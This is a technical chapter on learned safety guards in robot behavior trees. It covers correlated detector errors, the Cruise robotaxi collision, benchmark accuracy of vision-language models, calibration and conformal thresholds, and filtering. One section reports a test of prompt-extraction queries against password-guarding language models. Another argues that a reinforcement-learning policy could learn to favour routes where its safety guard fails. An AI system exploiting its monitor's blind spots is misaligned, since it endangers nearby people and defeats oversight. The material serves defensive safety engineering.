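The worker two meters ahead is visible for 20 frames before the robot arrives. Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. That rate alone doesn't determine the chance of missing the worker in all 20. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all 20 frames have the same result, it is 10%.

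Real errors lie between these extremes. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show the same worker in the same clothes, nearly the same posture, and the same lighting, so whatever made the detector miss the worker in one frame will probably do so in the next. But the worker takes up more of the image as the robot approaches, and may stand up or turn around, so the detector may succeed in a later frame.

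Each encounter can be given its own miss rate m. The miss rate per frame is then the average of m over all encounters, but the chance of missing all 20 frames is the average of m²⁰, which the hardest encounters dominate. For example, suppose the detector never finds the person in 5% of encounters and misses about 5.3% of frames, independently, in the rest. It still misses 10% of frames overall, but the chance of missing someone in all 20 is 5%, almost entirely because of the encounters in which it never finds the person. If these made up 1% of encounters and the overall rate stayed the same, that chance would be 1%. The two detectors have the same error rate per frame, so even a careful measurement of that rate cannot distinguish them.

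Even if the detector finds the worker in one of the 20 frames, that detection may come too late. If the warehouse robot needs half a meter to stop, the detector must find the worker by the 16th frame, when exactly that distance remains. At two meters per second, the robot needs two meters to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and only the first frame is early enough. The chance of a detection too late to prevent contact is then 10%, even if all errors are independent. The rate at which a detector eventually finds a person is therefore of little use without the robot's speed and the distance at which the person first appears. The Collision Monitor partly accounts for this with zones that change with speed, so a robot can have a larger zone at 1.0 meters per second than at 0.5.

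An early detection can also be lost. The tree starts over at every tick, so if the detector finds the worker in frame 5 and misses them in frame 6, the Fallback ticks Stop for frame 5 and Drive for frame 6. Unless a filter carries the detection over several frames, the robot brakes for a tenth of a second and sets off again.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after its software misclassified a collision. As in a behavior tree guard, a classification selected the safety response. However, the car is not known to have used a behavior tree, and the classifier may not have been a trained model.

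Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains how the software was meant to work. A collision detection subsystem recognized an impact and chose what to do next. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was. The choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Reduced to the error that mattered, the logic would look like this as a behavior tree:

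```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── SideImpact?     condition
│   └── PullOver        action
└── StayStationary      action
```

A human driver in the next lane had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her. The software "inaccurately characterized" this as a lateral collision and commanded the car to pull over. In the tree above, this corresponds to SideImpact? wrongly returning Success. Cruise, summarizing an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, says a mapping error also contributed, because it kept the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane.

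Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from Exponent's analysis and an accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about six meters at up to 12 kilometers per hour. A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The trapped pedestrian eventually caused wheel slip, which put the car into a degraded mode that brought it to a stop. Otherwise the maneuver might have continued for up to 30 meters.

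Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies, in which a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A missed detection in a safety guard is the same kind of problem, so a search for broken components will not find it.

The seconds before the impact show how an average can mislead. The car began tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. It lost track of her two seconds before the impact and after that recognized her only intermittently. If the tracking had no earlier gaps, it failed for at most about 5% of the time, all in the last two seconds. She entered the car's lane about 6.6 meters ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The command to brake came 0.25 seconds before the impact, after the software had registered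 an unclassified obstacle in the lane.

Cruise wrote in its summary that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is hard to reconcile with that timing. Koopman's figures come from reports that Cruise commissioned and published with parts blacked out, so they are unlikely to be biased against the company.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and issued an update. It reported that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. It estimated that the flaw could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its review of driving data and simulations took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. The affected software dated back to October 2021, almost two years before the collision.

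## Error rates in testing and in use

The calculations above used invented miss rates, such as 5% per check or 10% per frame. Fakhruldeen and colleagues measured error rates for their chemistry robot. They scored each of its trained models on recorded test data and then on the working robot, where the score was usually lower.

### Nine models on a chemistry robot

Besides capping vials, the robot lowers a rack of vials into a holder. Each job has two learned conditions, and each condition draws on two or three models, one per sensor:

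| Condition | Sensor | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap seated properly | Camera | 98.8% | 88% |
| Cap seated properly | Force | 95% | 96% |
| Cap seated properly | Touch | 85.9% | 82% |
| Cap tight | Force | 99% | 94% |
| Cap tight | Touch | 98.3% | 76% |
| Rack aligned | Camera | 98% | 95% |
| Rack aligned | Depth | 99% | 80% |
| Rack inserted | Force | 99% | 94% |
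| Rack inserted | Camera | 99% | 90% |

(For the force model in the "rack inserted" condition, the paper's text gives a test accuracy of 95% instead.)

For the last column, Fakhruldeen and colleagues ran 50 trials, alternating between good and bad outcomes. They produced badly seated caps by shifting the gripper randomly by up to 10 millimeters, the radius of the vial's neck, and loose caps by starting the quarter turn from a position in which the cap could not lock.

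Eight of the nine models had higher error rates on the robot than in testing. The error rate rose from 1.2% to 12% for the camera model for seated caps, from 1.7% to 24% for the touch model for tight caps, and from 1% to 20% for the depth model for the rack.

With only 50 trials, a score of 88% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 76% and 94%. The standard error is twice the 2.3 points the paper reports. The three large drops are still too big to be chance, but the touch model's fall from 85.9% to 82% and the force model's slight rise could easily be chance.

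In complete runs, the robot inserted the rack correctly 23 times out of 25 (92%) and sealed the vial 88% of the time. The tree failed to detect two of the three unsealed vials. Fakhruldeen and colleagues do not report whether it detected the two failed insertions.

### Why the scores fall

Fakhruldeen and colleagues attribute the camera model's drop to caps that sat very close to the correct position, and to the small training set. The caps alone could account for the whole drop. For example, a model that is right in 99.5% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones would score 98.9% if 2% of the test images were borderline, but 87.7% if 40% of the trials on the robot were. For a person detector, the borderline cases are people half hidden by a shelf or standing at the distance that counts as near.

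More data from the same setup does not necessarily help. The depth model for the rack had 3,500 training images per class, several times as many as the models for the caps had, and still lost 19 points. A model trained in one room can depend on that room's lamps, camera mount and background, and test images from the same room will not reveal this dependence.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found signs of this on a larger scale. They used recordings from 14 collections to test 13 models that judge whether a robot's attempt at a task succeeded. Five of the specialist models could be compared with the general-purpose models they were developed from, and all five did worse. The usual training collections each come from a single campaign, with one robot and one camera position. Many also contain staged failures, so a model can learn to recognize the staging.

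Rare hazards cause a different problem, because the training data may not contain them. If one image in a thousand shows a worker lying on the floor, a random sample of 600 images has a 55% chance of including none. A test set of similar size will probably lack them too, and then the test score is the same whether or not the model can recognize a person lying down.

Force readings on the seated cap held steady at 95% and 96%, possibly because a wrist sensor does not depend on lighting or viewpoint, but the force model for tight caps lost five percentage points.

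### What an accuracy figure hides

Accuracy mixes two error rates. If h is the share of cases in which the hazard is present, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)(1 − f).

When hazards are rare, missed detections have little effect on a detector's overall accuracy. Suppose a person is near a warehouse robot in 1% of its frames. A detector that always reports "nobody" is 99% accurate. A detector that misses 2% of people and raises false alarms in 2% of empty frames is 98% accurate. One that misses half of all people and raises false alarms in 1.5% of empty frames is also 98% accurate.

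The touch model for tight caps, for example, had an accuracy of 76% in 50 trials, which means 12 errors (13 according to the text). If all 12 were loose caps that the model classified as tight, it missed 12 of the 25 loose caps. That is a miss rate of 48%, about the same as random guessing, despite the 76% accuracy.

Even the 76% figure depends on the equal mix of loose and tight caps. By the earlier estimate, about seven of eight checks in a complete run concern a loose cap, so the same model would be right only about 58% of the time. The robot did far better because its tree also used the force model's output.

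For the other models, the paper does not separate missed detections from false alarms. The camera model made six errors on seated caps, and anywhere from none to all six could be missed detections. With 25 bad placements in the test, its miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

### How well vision-language models judge a scene

An engineer who writes a condition as a question to a VLM often has no test score for that question and has to rely on published benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks vary widely, sometimes for the same model.

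Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, tested VLMs in a simulated household. A planning program chose the robot's actions, and the VLM did the work of condition nodes. Before each action it answered yes-or-no questions about whether the action was possible, and afterwards about whether it had worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 varied greatly with the question, and also between the benchmark's three difficulty levels:

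| Fact to judge | Accuracy of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| The robot is holding the object | 86–98% |
| One object is on top of another | 84–94% |
| One object is inside another | 67–94% |
| One object is next to another | 52–73% |
| A door, drawer or window is open | 53–59% |
| The object is within reach | 42–63% |

The weak results for "next to" and "within reach" are discouraging for a guard, since "person near" is a question of the same type.

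An episode could require up to 120 such answers, and one wrong answer could make the plan fail. At 99% accuracy with independent errors, the chance of getting all 120 right is 30%. When five open-weight models supplied the answers, the robot completed on average 5% of the household tasks. It completed 46% of the tasks in a simpler world of colored blocks, where every block was in view.

Merler and colleagues do not give separate rates for the two kinds of error, but they describe how the consequences differ. A false Failure makes the planner reject an action that would have worked, often leaving it with no way to reach the goal. A false Success makes it attempt an impossible action, sometimes repeatedly. In one example, a model classified an open window as closed because it detected no gap in the frame, so the robot tried to open it.

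In ViPlan, that mistake only wastes time because the simulator does not execute impossible actions and leaves the scene unchanged, but a warehouse robot has no such protection.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest questions, those about things out of view, and takes the answers from the simulator. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) removed this help in *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, the robot has to fetch a book that is out of view, and a radio stands behind its gripper. The model mistakes the radio for the book and answers that the robot is already holding the book, which is a false Success. Azran and colleagues warn that a VLM's probabilities can't be trusted for things outside the image, because its training questions are mostly about things inside it. They give examples but no error rates.

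On real robots, accuracy varies widely between models. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 checks from a robot arm working in seven scenes, such as whether the gripper is empty before a pick or holds the object after it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got all of them right and Gemini 3 Pro 98.4%, while GPT-5.2 got 58.2%. A typical error of the weaker models was to report an empty gripper after a successful pick. This false Failure is the less dangerous error here because it leads to another attempt, but it can still stop all progress. With GPT-5.2, the robot completed none of its 20 sorting trials, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.

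GPT-5.2 scored 86–98% on whether a simulated robot was holding something but did badly on nearly the same question about a real one. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a single check by Guo and colleagues can combine several facts. But the camera position and the scene evidently matter a great deal, so a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to its accuracy on a different robot.

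The perfect score is also uncertain, because a model that makes no errors in 61 checks could still have a true error rate of almost 5%. Guo and colleagues ran each model three times, but repeating the same 61 cases adds little evidence about new cases.

In FailBench, the same Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 13 models, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts, and three quarters of its failures happened naturally. Many are hard to notice, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole.

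The models' performance depended most on what they had to see. They did very well when the outcome could be judged by which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact.

Navasardyan and colleagues also found that when the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded. This is the dangerous kind of error in a check on a finished action. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means that the two error rates add up to 46%, so a model that wrongly rejected 10% of the successes would wrongly pass 36% of the failures. Longer reasoning did not remove the bias, and the models reasoned at greater length when they were wrong. Cropping the image to the part that decides the outcome improved the strongest model's result by about two points.

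*Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) reports misses and false alarms separately, but for a different kind of check, one that looks for questions with a false premise, such as a question about the color of a forklift when the picture contains none. For questions about driving, indoor scenes and science, the check caught 79–84% of the false premises and raised false alarms on 6–7% of the sound questions. For robotics, it wrongly replaced 34% of the answers to sound questions. On the two data sets used for development, it had caught 92% and 96% of the false premises, more than in any domain of the final benchmark. A designer relying on the development figures would have expected less than half the misses that occurred.

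Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those in these tests, so a system built today would probably score higher. But some of the difficulty comes from the images, and a better model cannot remove it. Fakhruldeen and colleagues left the camera out of their check for tight caps because even people could not tell a tight cap from a loose one in its pictures.

### Training a policy under a guard that makes mistakes

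So far the robot's behavior has been fixed, and only the guard's model has been trained. But an action such as Drive can also be learned, through *reinforcement learning*. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, toward those that bring more reward. If it learns with a fallible guard in place, it may learn to go where the guard fails. This claim is based on how reinforcement learning works, not on experiments.

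The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a guard in this setting a *shield*, a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. It recommends training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward, on the action the robot actually carried out. If the policy proposes driving and the guard makes the robot stop, the critic learns from the reward for stopping.

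The robot makes no deliveries while it is stopped, so the critic assigns a low value to situations in which the guard stops it. The critic also lowers the value of situations that lead to a stop, because each estimate includes expected future reward. The policy then learns to turn away before the guard stops the robot. With a perfect guard, this is what a designer would want, since the robot can avoid being stopped only by staying away from people.

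A fallible guard also fails to interrupt the robot when a person is near but the detector misses them. The robot then earns the same reward for driving past an undetected worker as for driving down an empty aisle, unless something else in the training penalizes it. Routes with fewer interruptions earn more reward, so training makes them more frequent, even if no part of the robot represents the guard or its weaknesses.

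Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 0.1 for each tick it stands still. In a well-lit aisle, the detector finds the workers and the robot waits for 50 ticks on an average trip, which leaves 5 points. In a dim aisle, the detector misses the workers, so the robot doesn't wait and earns the full 10. If one trip in a thousand through the dim aisle ends in a collision, the well-lit aisle scores higher on average only if the collision penalty exceeds 5,000 points. The dim aisle would still score higher with a penalty of 1,000 points, which a designer might consider severe because it cancels the reward for a hundred deliveries.

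A penalty for passing too close to people would be a stronger deterrent, because close passes are far more common than collisions. But if the training software measures the distance with the same detector, it won't record a close pass when the detector misses the person.

The detector's overall miss rate would also rise, even if the detector didn't change. Say it misses 1% of workers in well-lit aisles and 40% in dim ones. If 5% of the robot's encounters with workers take place in dim aisles, it misses about 3% overall. If training raises that share to 60%, it misses about 24%. An overall miss rate measured before the training would no longer apply.

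The effect requires errors that depend on something the policy can influence, such as the choice of aisle, the speed or the direction of approach. A policy cannot exploit random errors, because no route has more of them than another, but detectors tend to fail in particular kinds of scene. The robot must also explore enough during training to encounter those scenes.

*RECREG* (2026) addresses a related problem. Its shield relies on an estimate of which situations are safe, and early in learning it can wrongly allow unsafe actions. An older method, Recovery RL, trains the task policy only to maximize reward with the shield in place. RECREG instead builds safety into the task policy's learning rule, so the policy is itself trained to avoid danger when the shield fails to block an unsafe action. According to the paper, this matters when reward and safety conflict, as they do in the dim aisle.

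The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not use perception. It computes the risk of every action from a model of the environment and blocks the risky ones throughout training. In a small grid world with pools of lava, the shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few accidents, while an agent without a shield kept having accidents until the end of training.

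A warehouse robot could train in a similar way in simulation, where the guard can get every person's position directly from the simulator. The guard would then stop the robot in dim and well-lit aisles alike, so the policy would gain nothing by preferring dim ones. The guard has to use its detector again on a real warehouse floor, so engineers would still need to measure the miss rate on the routes the trained robot takes.

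## Confidence thresholds and persistence times

Once engineers know how often a model errs, the easiest thing to change is the confidence threshold that turns its score into a status, since they don't have to retrain the model. If they lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10, PersonNear? returns Success for more images, so the robot misses fewer people but stops more often when no one is near. Rules about time, such as requiring the model to detect a person in three frames before the robot stops, involve the same trade-off.

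### The cheapest cut-off

Let p be the probability that a person is near, given the current image. Let c_m be the cost of a miss and c_f the cost of a false alarm. If the robot drives, the expected cost is p × c_m. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_f. The safety branch should therefore start when

p ≥ c_f / (c_f + c_m).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the robot should stop when the probability that a person is present exceeds 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The robot should then stop for a vague shape even if the chance that it is a person is only 0.2%. The clearance guard AreaClear? may therefore return Success only if the probability that the floor is clear is above 99.9%.

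Some checks need a high cut-off instead. Transit officials told Kelley that they wanted few false alarms from his bus-stop inspection agent, because each one sends out a repair crew. If a wasted trip is three times as bad as leaving damage until the next inspection, the cut-off is 75%. His agent recognized 84% of the images that showed a need for maintenance and raised false alarms on 1.5% of the others, which fits the officials' preference. But an engineer could not have tuned it further, because its VLM outputs sentences with no score to compare with a cut-off.

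For a moving robot, how much a miss matters also depends on distance. A miss on one tick matters little two meters from a worker, because the detector can still pick up the worker in the next image, but the same miss causes a collision at the last point where braking still helps. The best confidence threshold therefore falls as the robot gets closer, and a single threshold low enough for that last point will cause many needless stops farther away.

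### The price in needless stops

Suppose a robot stops whenever its detector reports a person. The detector finds 99% of people and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, and a person is near in 1 of 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks, a person is near in 100, and the robot stops in 99 of those. It also stops in 4,995 of the 99,900 empty scenes, so 98% of its 5,094 stops are unnecessary.

By the cost rule, the robot should still stop at every alarm, because an alarm raises the probability of a person from 0.1% to about 1.9%, well above the cut-off for a cost ratio of 1,000. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the needless stops cost 4,995 units, and the other 99 stops prevent a loss of 99,000 units.

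At a 5% false-alarm rate, a robot that checks ten times a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. It would hardly move, and someone would soon raise the cut-off or switch the guard off. For half of all stops to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% with the detection rate still at 99%. This would take a better model or more evidence, because raising the cut-off also lowers the detection rate.

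With a hazard in 1 of 1,000 checks and a cost ratio of 1,000, a robot without a detector would do about equally well by always driving or always standing still. This detector makes driving worthwhile because a "nobody near" result lowers the probability that a person is near to about 1 in 95,000.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a true probability, and a model's score may not be one. If a person is nearby in 1% of the frames that score 0.001, a robot that drives at that score takes ten times the intended risk. An engineer can check this by collecting frames with scores around 0.001 and counting how many have a person nearby. If the model is well calibrated, only about ten in 10,000 will, so checking calibration at the scores that matter for a guard takes a lot of data.

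A score can also be well calibrated for the training data and wrong on the warehouse floor. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of images with and without the hazard, although the hazard is rare in use. If the images otherwise look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

odds in use = odds from the score × (hazard odds in use / hazard odds in training).

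A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. If a person is near in 1 of 1,000 checks, the corrected odds are 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. That is almost exactly the cost-based cut-off for a ratio of 1,000, so the default threshold of 0.5 would be right here by coincidence. An engineer who lowered it to 0.001 to follow the cost rule would make the robot stop even when the probability that a person is near is about one in a million.

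A common way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling. The engineer divides the model's raw output by a constant before converting it into a probability, and chooses the constant that best fits a set of labeled images kept out of training. This changes the scores but not their order, so a coat on a hook that scored higher than a kneeling worker will still score higher.

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues convert a vision model's score into a lower bound on the probability that it has identified an object correctly. In their example, a score of 0.32 corresponds to a probability of at least 80%, so reading the score as a percentage would greatly understate the model's reliability. But a bound of 80% is much too weak for a guard that should stop the robot at 0.1%.

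### Choosing the cut-off by counting misses

An engineer can also do without probabilities and set the cut-off by counting misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that does this with a mathematical guarantee. Applied to PersonNear?, it has four steps:

1. Collect n images that show a person near the robot and that played no part in training.
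2. Run the model on each image and record the score.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α.
4. Use the highest cut-off for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where m is the number of the n images that the cut-off would miss.

Step 4 is a special case of their general formula. They use a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases (here, 1 minus the cut-off), and choose the smallest λ for which

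n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

R(λ) is the average loss on the n images and B is the largest possible loss. If a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, then B = 1 and n × R(λ) = m, which gives step 4. The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next image is at most α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2021 tutorial, describes the method as ordinary tuning with a slightly stricter target than α.

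With 999 images and a target of 1%, the detector may miss nine of them, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If nothing distinguishes a new image of a person from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The detector misses the person only if the score falls in one of the lowest ten places, which has a 1% chance. This argument works for any model, but a poor one needs a lower cut-off and so causes more false alarms.

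(The same steps appear in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) with the cut-off itself as the setting. Its printed formula takes the smallest cut-off that meets the target, which would always be zero and flag everything. The largest must be meant.)

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, setting a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp's pixels that the model could miss. They calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the result on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average share missed across splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. On similar data, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduced false positives by 23–42% on average at the same targets by accounting for the later calibration while training the model.

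The number of hazard images limits the miss rate the method can guarantee. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrated warning systems for drivers and for a grasping robot using only unsafe examples. They show that to guarantee a miss rate of α with 1/α − 1 examples or fewer, their system has to sound the alarm every time. That threshold is 99 examples for a miss rate of 1%, and about a million for a miss rate of one in a million. They also prove a lower limit on false alarms for systems that use only the order of the scores. With T unsafe examples, such a system can guarantee a miss rate of α only if its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)α. With 30 examples and a target of 1%, it would raise false alarms in at least 69% of safe situations.

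With a more modest target, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1% in many set-ups with real driving data. Most of the experiments used about 50 unsafe examples.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The miss rate that results from any single set can be higher or lower. Suppose an engineer has 99 images and sets the cut-off at the lowest score among them, which meets a target of 1% on average. The true miss rate exceeds 3% if all 99 images score above the lowest-scoring 3% of people, which has a probability of 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. About one in 20 warehouses that used this method would therefore have a guard with more than three times the intended miss rate.

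If the engineer increases the number of images to 299 and again sets the cut-off at the lowest score, they can be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. This simple case does not need Luo and colleagues' general formula, which gives about 15,000 examples for the same certainty.

The images must also come from separate encounters, since a hundred frames of one worker are little better than one. Even then, limiting misses per image does not limit missed encounters, because misses tend to occur together in neighboring frames. Feldman and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole runs. People watch a robot and stop it when it becomes unsafe, and the software saves only the state at which they stopped it. About 25 such states can be enough. A warning sounds whenever the robot's state comes within a certain distance of a saved one, and conformal prediction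 sets that distance. The guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs in which no warning sounds.

For the warehouse robot, an engineer could record n encounters and note, for each, the highest score reached while the robot still had time to brake. Step 4 would use these n scores instead of single-image scores.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the old images and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. New lamps, winter clothing, a replaced camera or a change in the robot's own behavior can break this assumption. In the earlier example, a guarantee from before the training would no longer have held once the robot had learned to prefer dim aisles, and nothing in the calibration would have revealed this.

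Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for a known change in conditions by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. If 5% of the calibration encounters took place in dim aisles and 60% of current encounters do, each dim image gets a weight of 12 and each well-lit image a weight of about 0.42. This assumes that people in dim aisles look the same as before and only the share of encounters there has changed.

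For cases where conditions change in unknown ways, Luo and colleagues prove a bound that adds a penalty for each calibration image, based on how much its distribution differs from that of the new image. With 1,000 calibration images, a difference of 0.1% per image raises the bound on the miss rate above 100%, so in practice the engineer has to collect new images and calibrate again. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because the method needs few images, but it is hard to notice that conditions have changed.

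### A guard for a secret password

Kelley tested a learned guard on language models that were supposed to keep a password secret. He gave each of six small models a password and told it not to reveal it, then sent it 120 queries designed to extract it. He repeated the test with a hazard guard in front of the model:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── AsksForPassword?   condition
│   └── HandleUnsafe       action
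└── Answer                 action
```

A language model answers the condition by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In one version, the same model checks the query and answers it. In the other, MixTAO does all the checking, because it had the best score as a classifier. The table gives the share of queries that led to a leak:

| Model that answers | No guard | Guard uses the same model | Guard uses MixTAO |
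|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Starling | 28.3% | 4.2% | 0% |
| OpenHermes | 76.7% | 2.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral | 32.5% | 0% | 4.2% |
| MixTAO | 75.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Vicuna | 20.0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The guard reduced leaks in every case, usually to almost none. The exception was OpenHermes guarded by MixTAO, which leaked the password 53 times, a protection rate of only 55.8%.

MixTAO's classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.98. *Recall* is the share of password-seeking queries that the classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The area summarizes both over all possible cut-offs, so it measures how well the model ranks dangerous queries above harmless ones. The guard uses only one cut-off, the point where "yes" becomes more probable than "no". A model can rank queries almost perfectly and still put many dangerous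 ones just below that point, in which case a lower cut-off would stop the leaks. Kelley plots precision against recall for the classifiers, but he tested the guard only at this cut-off.

A poor cut-off would explain the result for OpenHermes but not the other results in the column. If the classifier is deterministic, it returns the same status for a query whichever model answers afterwards. At least 53 queries must then have passed the guard in every run, and the other models must have withheld the secret on their own.

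MixTAO leaked it only twice, so the model would have had to protect it on at least 51 of those queries. Without a guard, MixTAO protected it on only 29 of all 120. OpenChat never leaked it, so that model would have had to protect it on at least 53, but did so on only 50 without a guard. Refusals by the answering models therefore can't explain their high scores, unless the models behaved differently behind the guard. More likely, the guard let different queries through in different runs, or something else went wrong with OpenHermes. Kelley doesn't explain the drop.

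Mistral leaked nothing when it guarded itself, although its classifier score was only 0.54, little better than guessing. A guard that blocks every query would also leak nothing, and the leak test could not detect needless refusals because it contained no harmless queries. Kelley included 120 harmless queries when he tested the classifiers and plotted their precision-recall curves, but he does not state the false-alarm rate at the cut-off the guard used.

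A conformal cut-off could use the same 120 dangerous queries. For a target of 5%, at most five of them could pass, since (5 + 1)/121 is just under 5%. But the 120 queries are variations on six originals, so they provide much less evidence than 120 independent queries would. The conformal guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which an attacker breaks by searching for a query that gets through.

### Scores that hover around the cut-off

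Suppose a worker stands at the edge of the robot's zone and the detector's scores on successive frames are 0.48, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.50, PersonNear? changes its status at every tick, and the robot brakes and sets off again several times a second. Engineers call this *chattering*. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that should recharge when its battery falls to 10%. Once the charge rises slightly above 10%, the tree returns to its other task, and the charge drops again.

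The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which uses separate thresholds for switching on and off. PersonNear? might switch to Success when confidence reaches 0.50 and back to Failure only when confidence falls below 0.30. Between those values, it keeps its last status. The low-battery warning in the ROS example has a similar buffer to keep it from flickering near its threshold.

The gap between the on and off levels should come from lowering the off level. Raising the on level to 0.70, with the off level at 0.50, would prevent chattering just as well, but the robot would no longer stop for a person who scores 0.60. Any cut-off produced by the cost rule or a conformal calibration should remain the on level.

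Hysteresis needs memory, which a classical condition does not have. With hysteresis, a score of 0.40 gives Success if a person was detected a moment ago and Failure otherwise. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* criticizes keeping such memory in hidden variables because they are not properties of the environment, so the tree alone no longer shows what the robot will do. For recharging, it proposes a small finite state machine that controls when charging starts and ends.

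*A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) introduces a node called *monitor* for this purpose. It runs the task and keeps testing a condition. When the condition becomes true, it interrupts the task and runs a recovery action to the end without testing the condition again. Then it starts over. With this node, the robot charges fully before it resumes work.

In a person guard, the recovery action could be "stand still for two seconds". Skipping the test during that time is safe because the robot isn't moving. But a recovery action that moves the robot, such as pulling over as the Cruise car did, would run to the end with no check on what was in the way.

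A timer avoids this problem because the tree continues to test the condition. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) replaces a condition called "Risk OK" with "Risk OK, and OK for the last T seconds". To do this, it adds a counter to the state. At each time step Δt, the counter grows by Δt/T if the risk is acceptable and returns to zero if it is not. The task may run once the counter reaches 1. (As printed, the rule also resets the counter on the step after it reaches 1, so a robot that followed it literally would work for one tick every T seconds. The counter should stay at 1 while the risk is acceptable.)

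The paper proves that this change doesn't affect its main result, which is that the robot reaches its goal in a limited time. In the paper's behavior tree, a learned controller runs while the risk is acceptable, another controller reduces the risk when it is not, and a conventional controller takes over when a time limit expires. The change only shifts some states from the learned controller to the risk-reducing one. The proof assumes that "Risk OK" is correct.

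A two-second timer would stop the warehouse robot at the first detection and let it drive again after 20 frames without one. If the detector finds a worker in frame 5 and misses them in frame 6, the robot stays stopped. The timer never delays an alarm, but it makes each false alarm stop the robot for at least two seconds. With independent false alarms in 5% of empty frames, all of the last 20 frames are clear only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the robot would stand still for almost two thirds of its working day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it could drive 98% of the time.

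### Waiting for more frames

A filter can also delay the alarm until several frames agree. A *k-of-n* rule returns Success if the detector found a person in at least k of the last n frames. Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of frames and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty ones, with all errors independent. Over five frames, the result depends heavily on k:

| Rule | False alarm, nobody near | Miss, person near | Earliest alarm |
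|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% | 1st frame |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3rd frame |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 5th frame |

If errors were independent from frame to frame, the middle rule would make both kinds much rarer than in a single frame. In an hour with nobody near, PersonNear? would wrongly return Success on about 42 ticks instead of 1,800. But real errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. If the detector misses a worker in all five frames, no choice of k helps, and a hanging coat that looks like a person can trigger all three rules.

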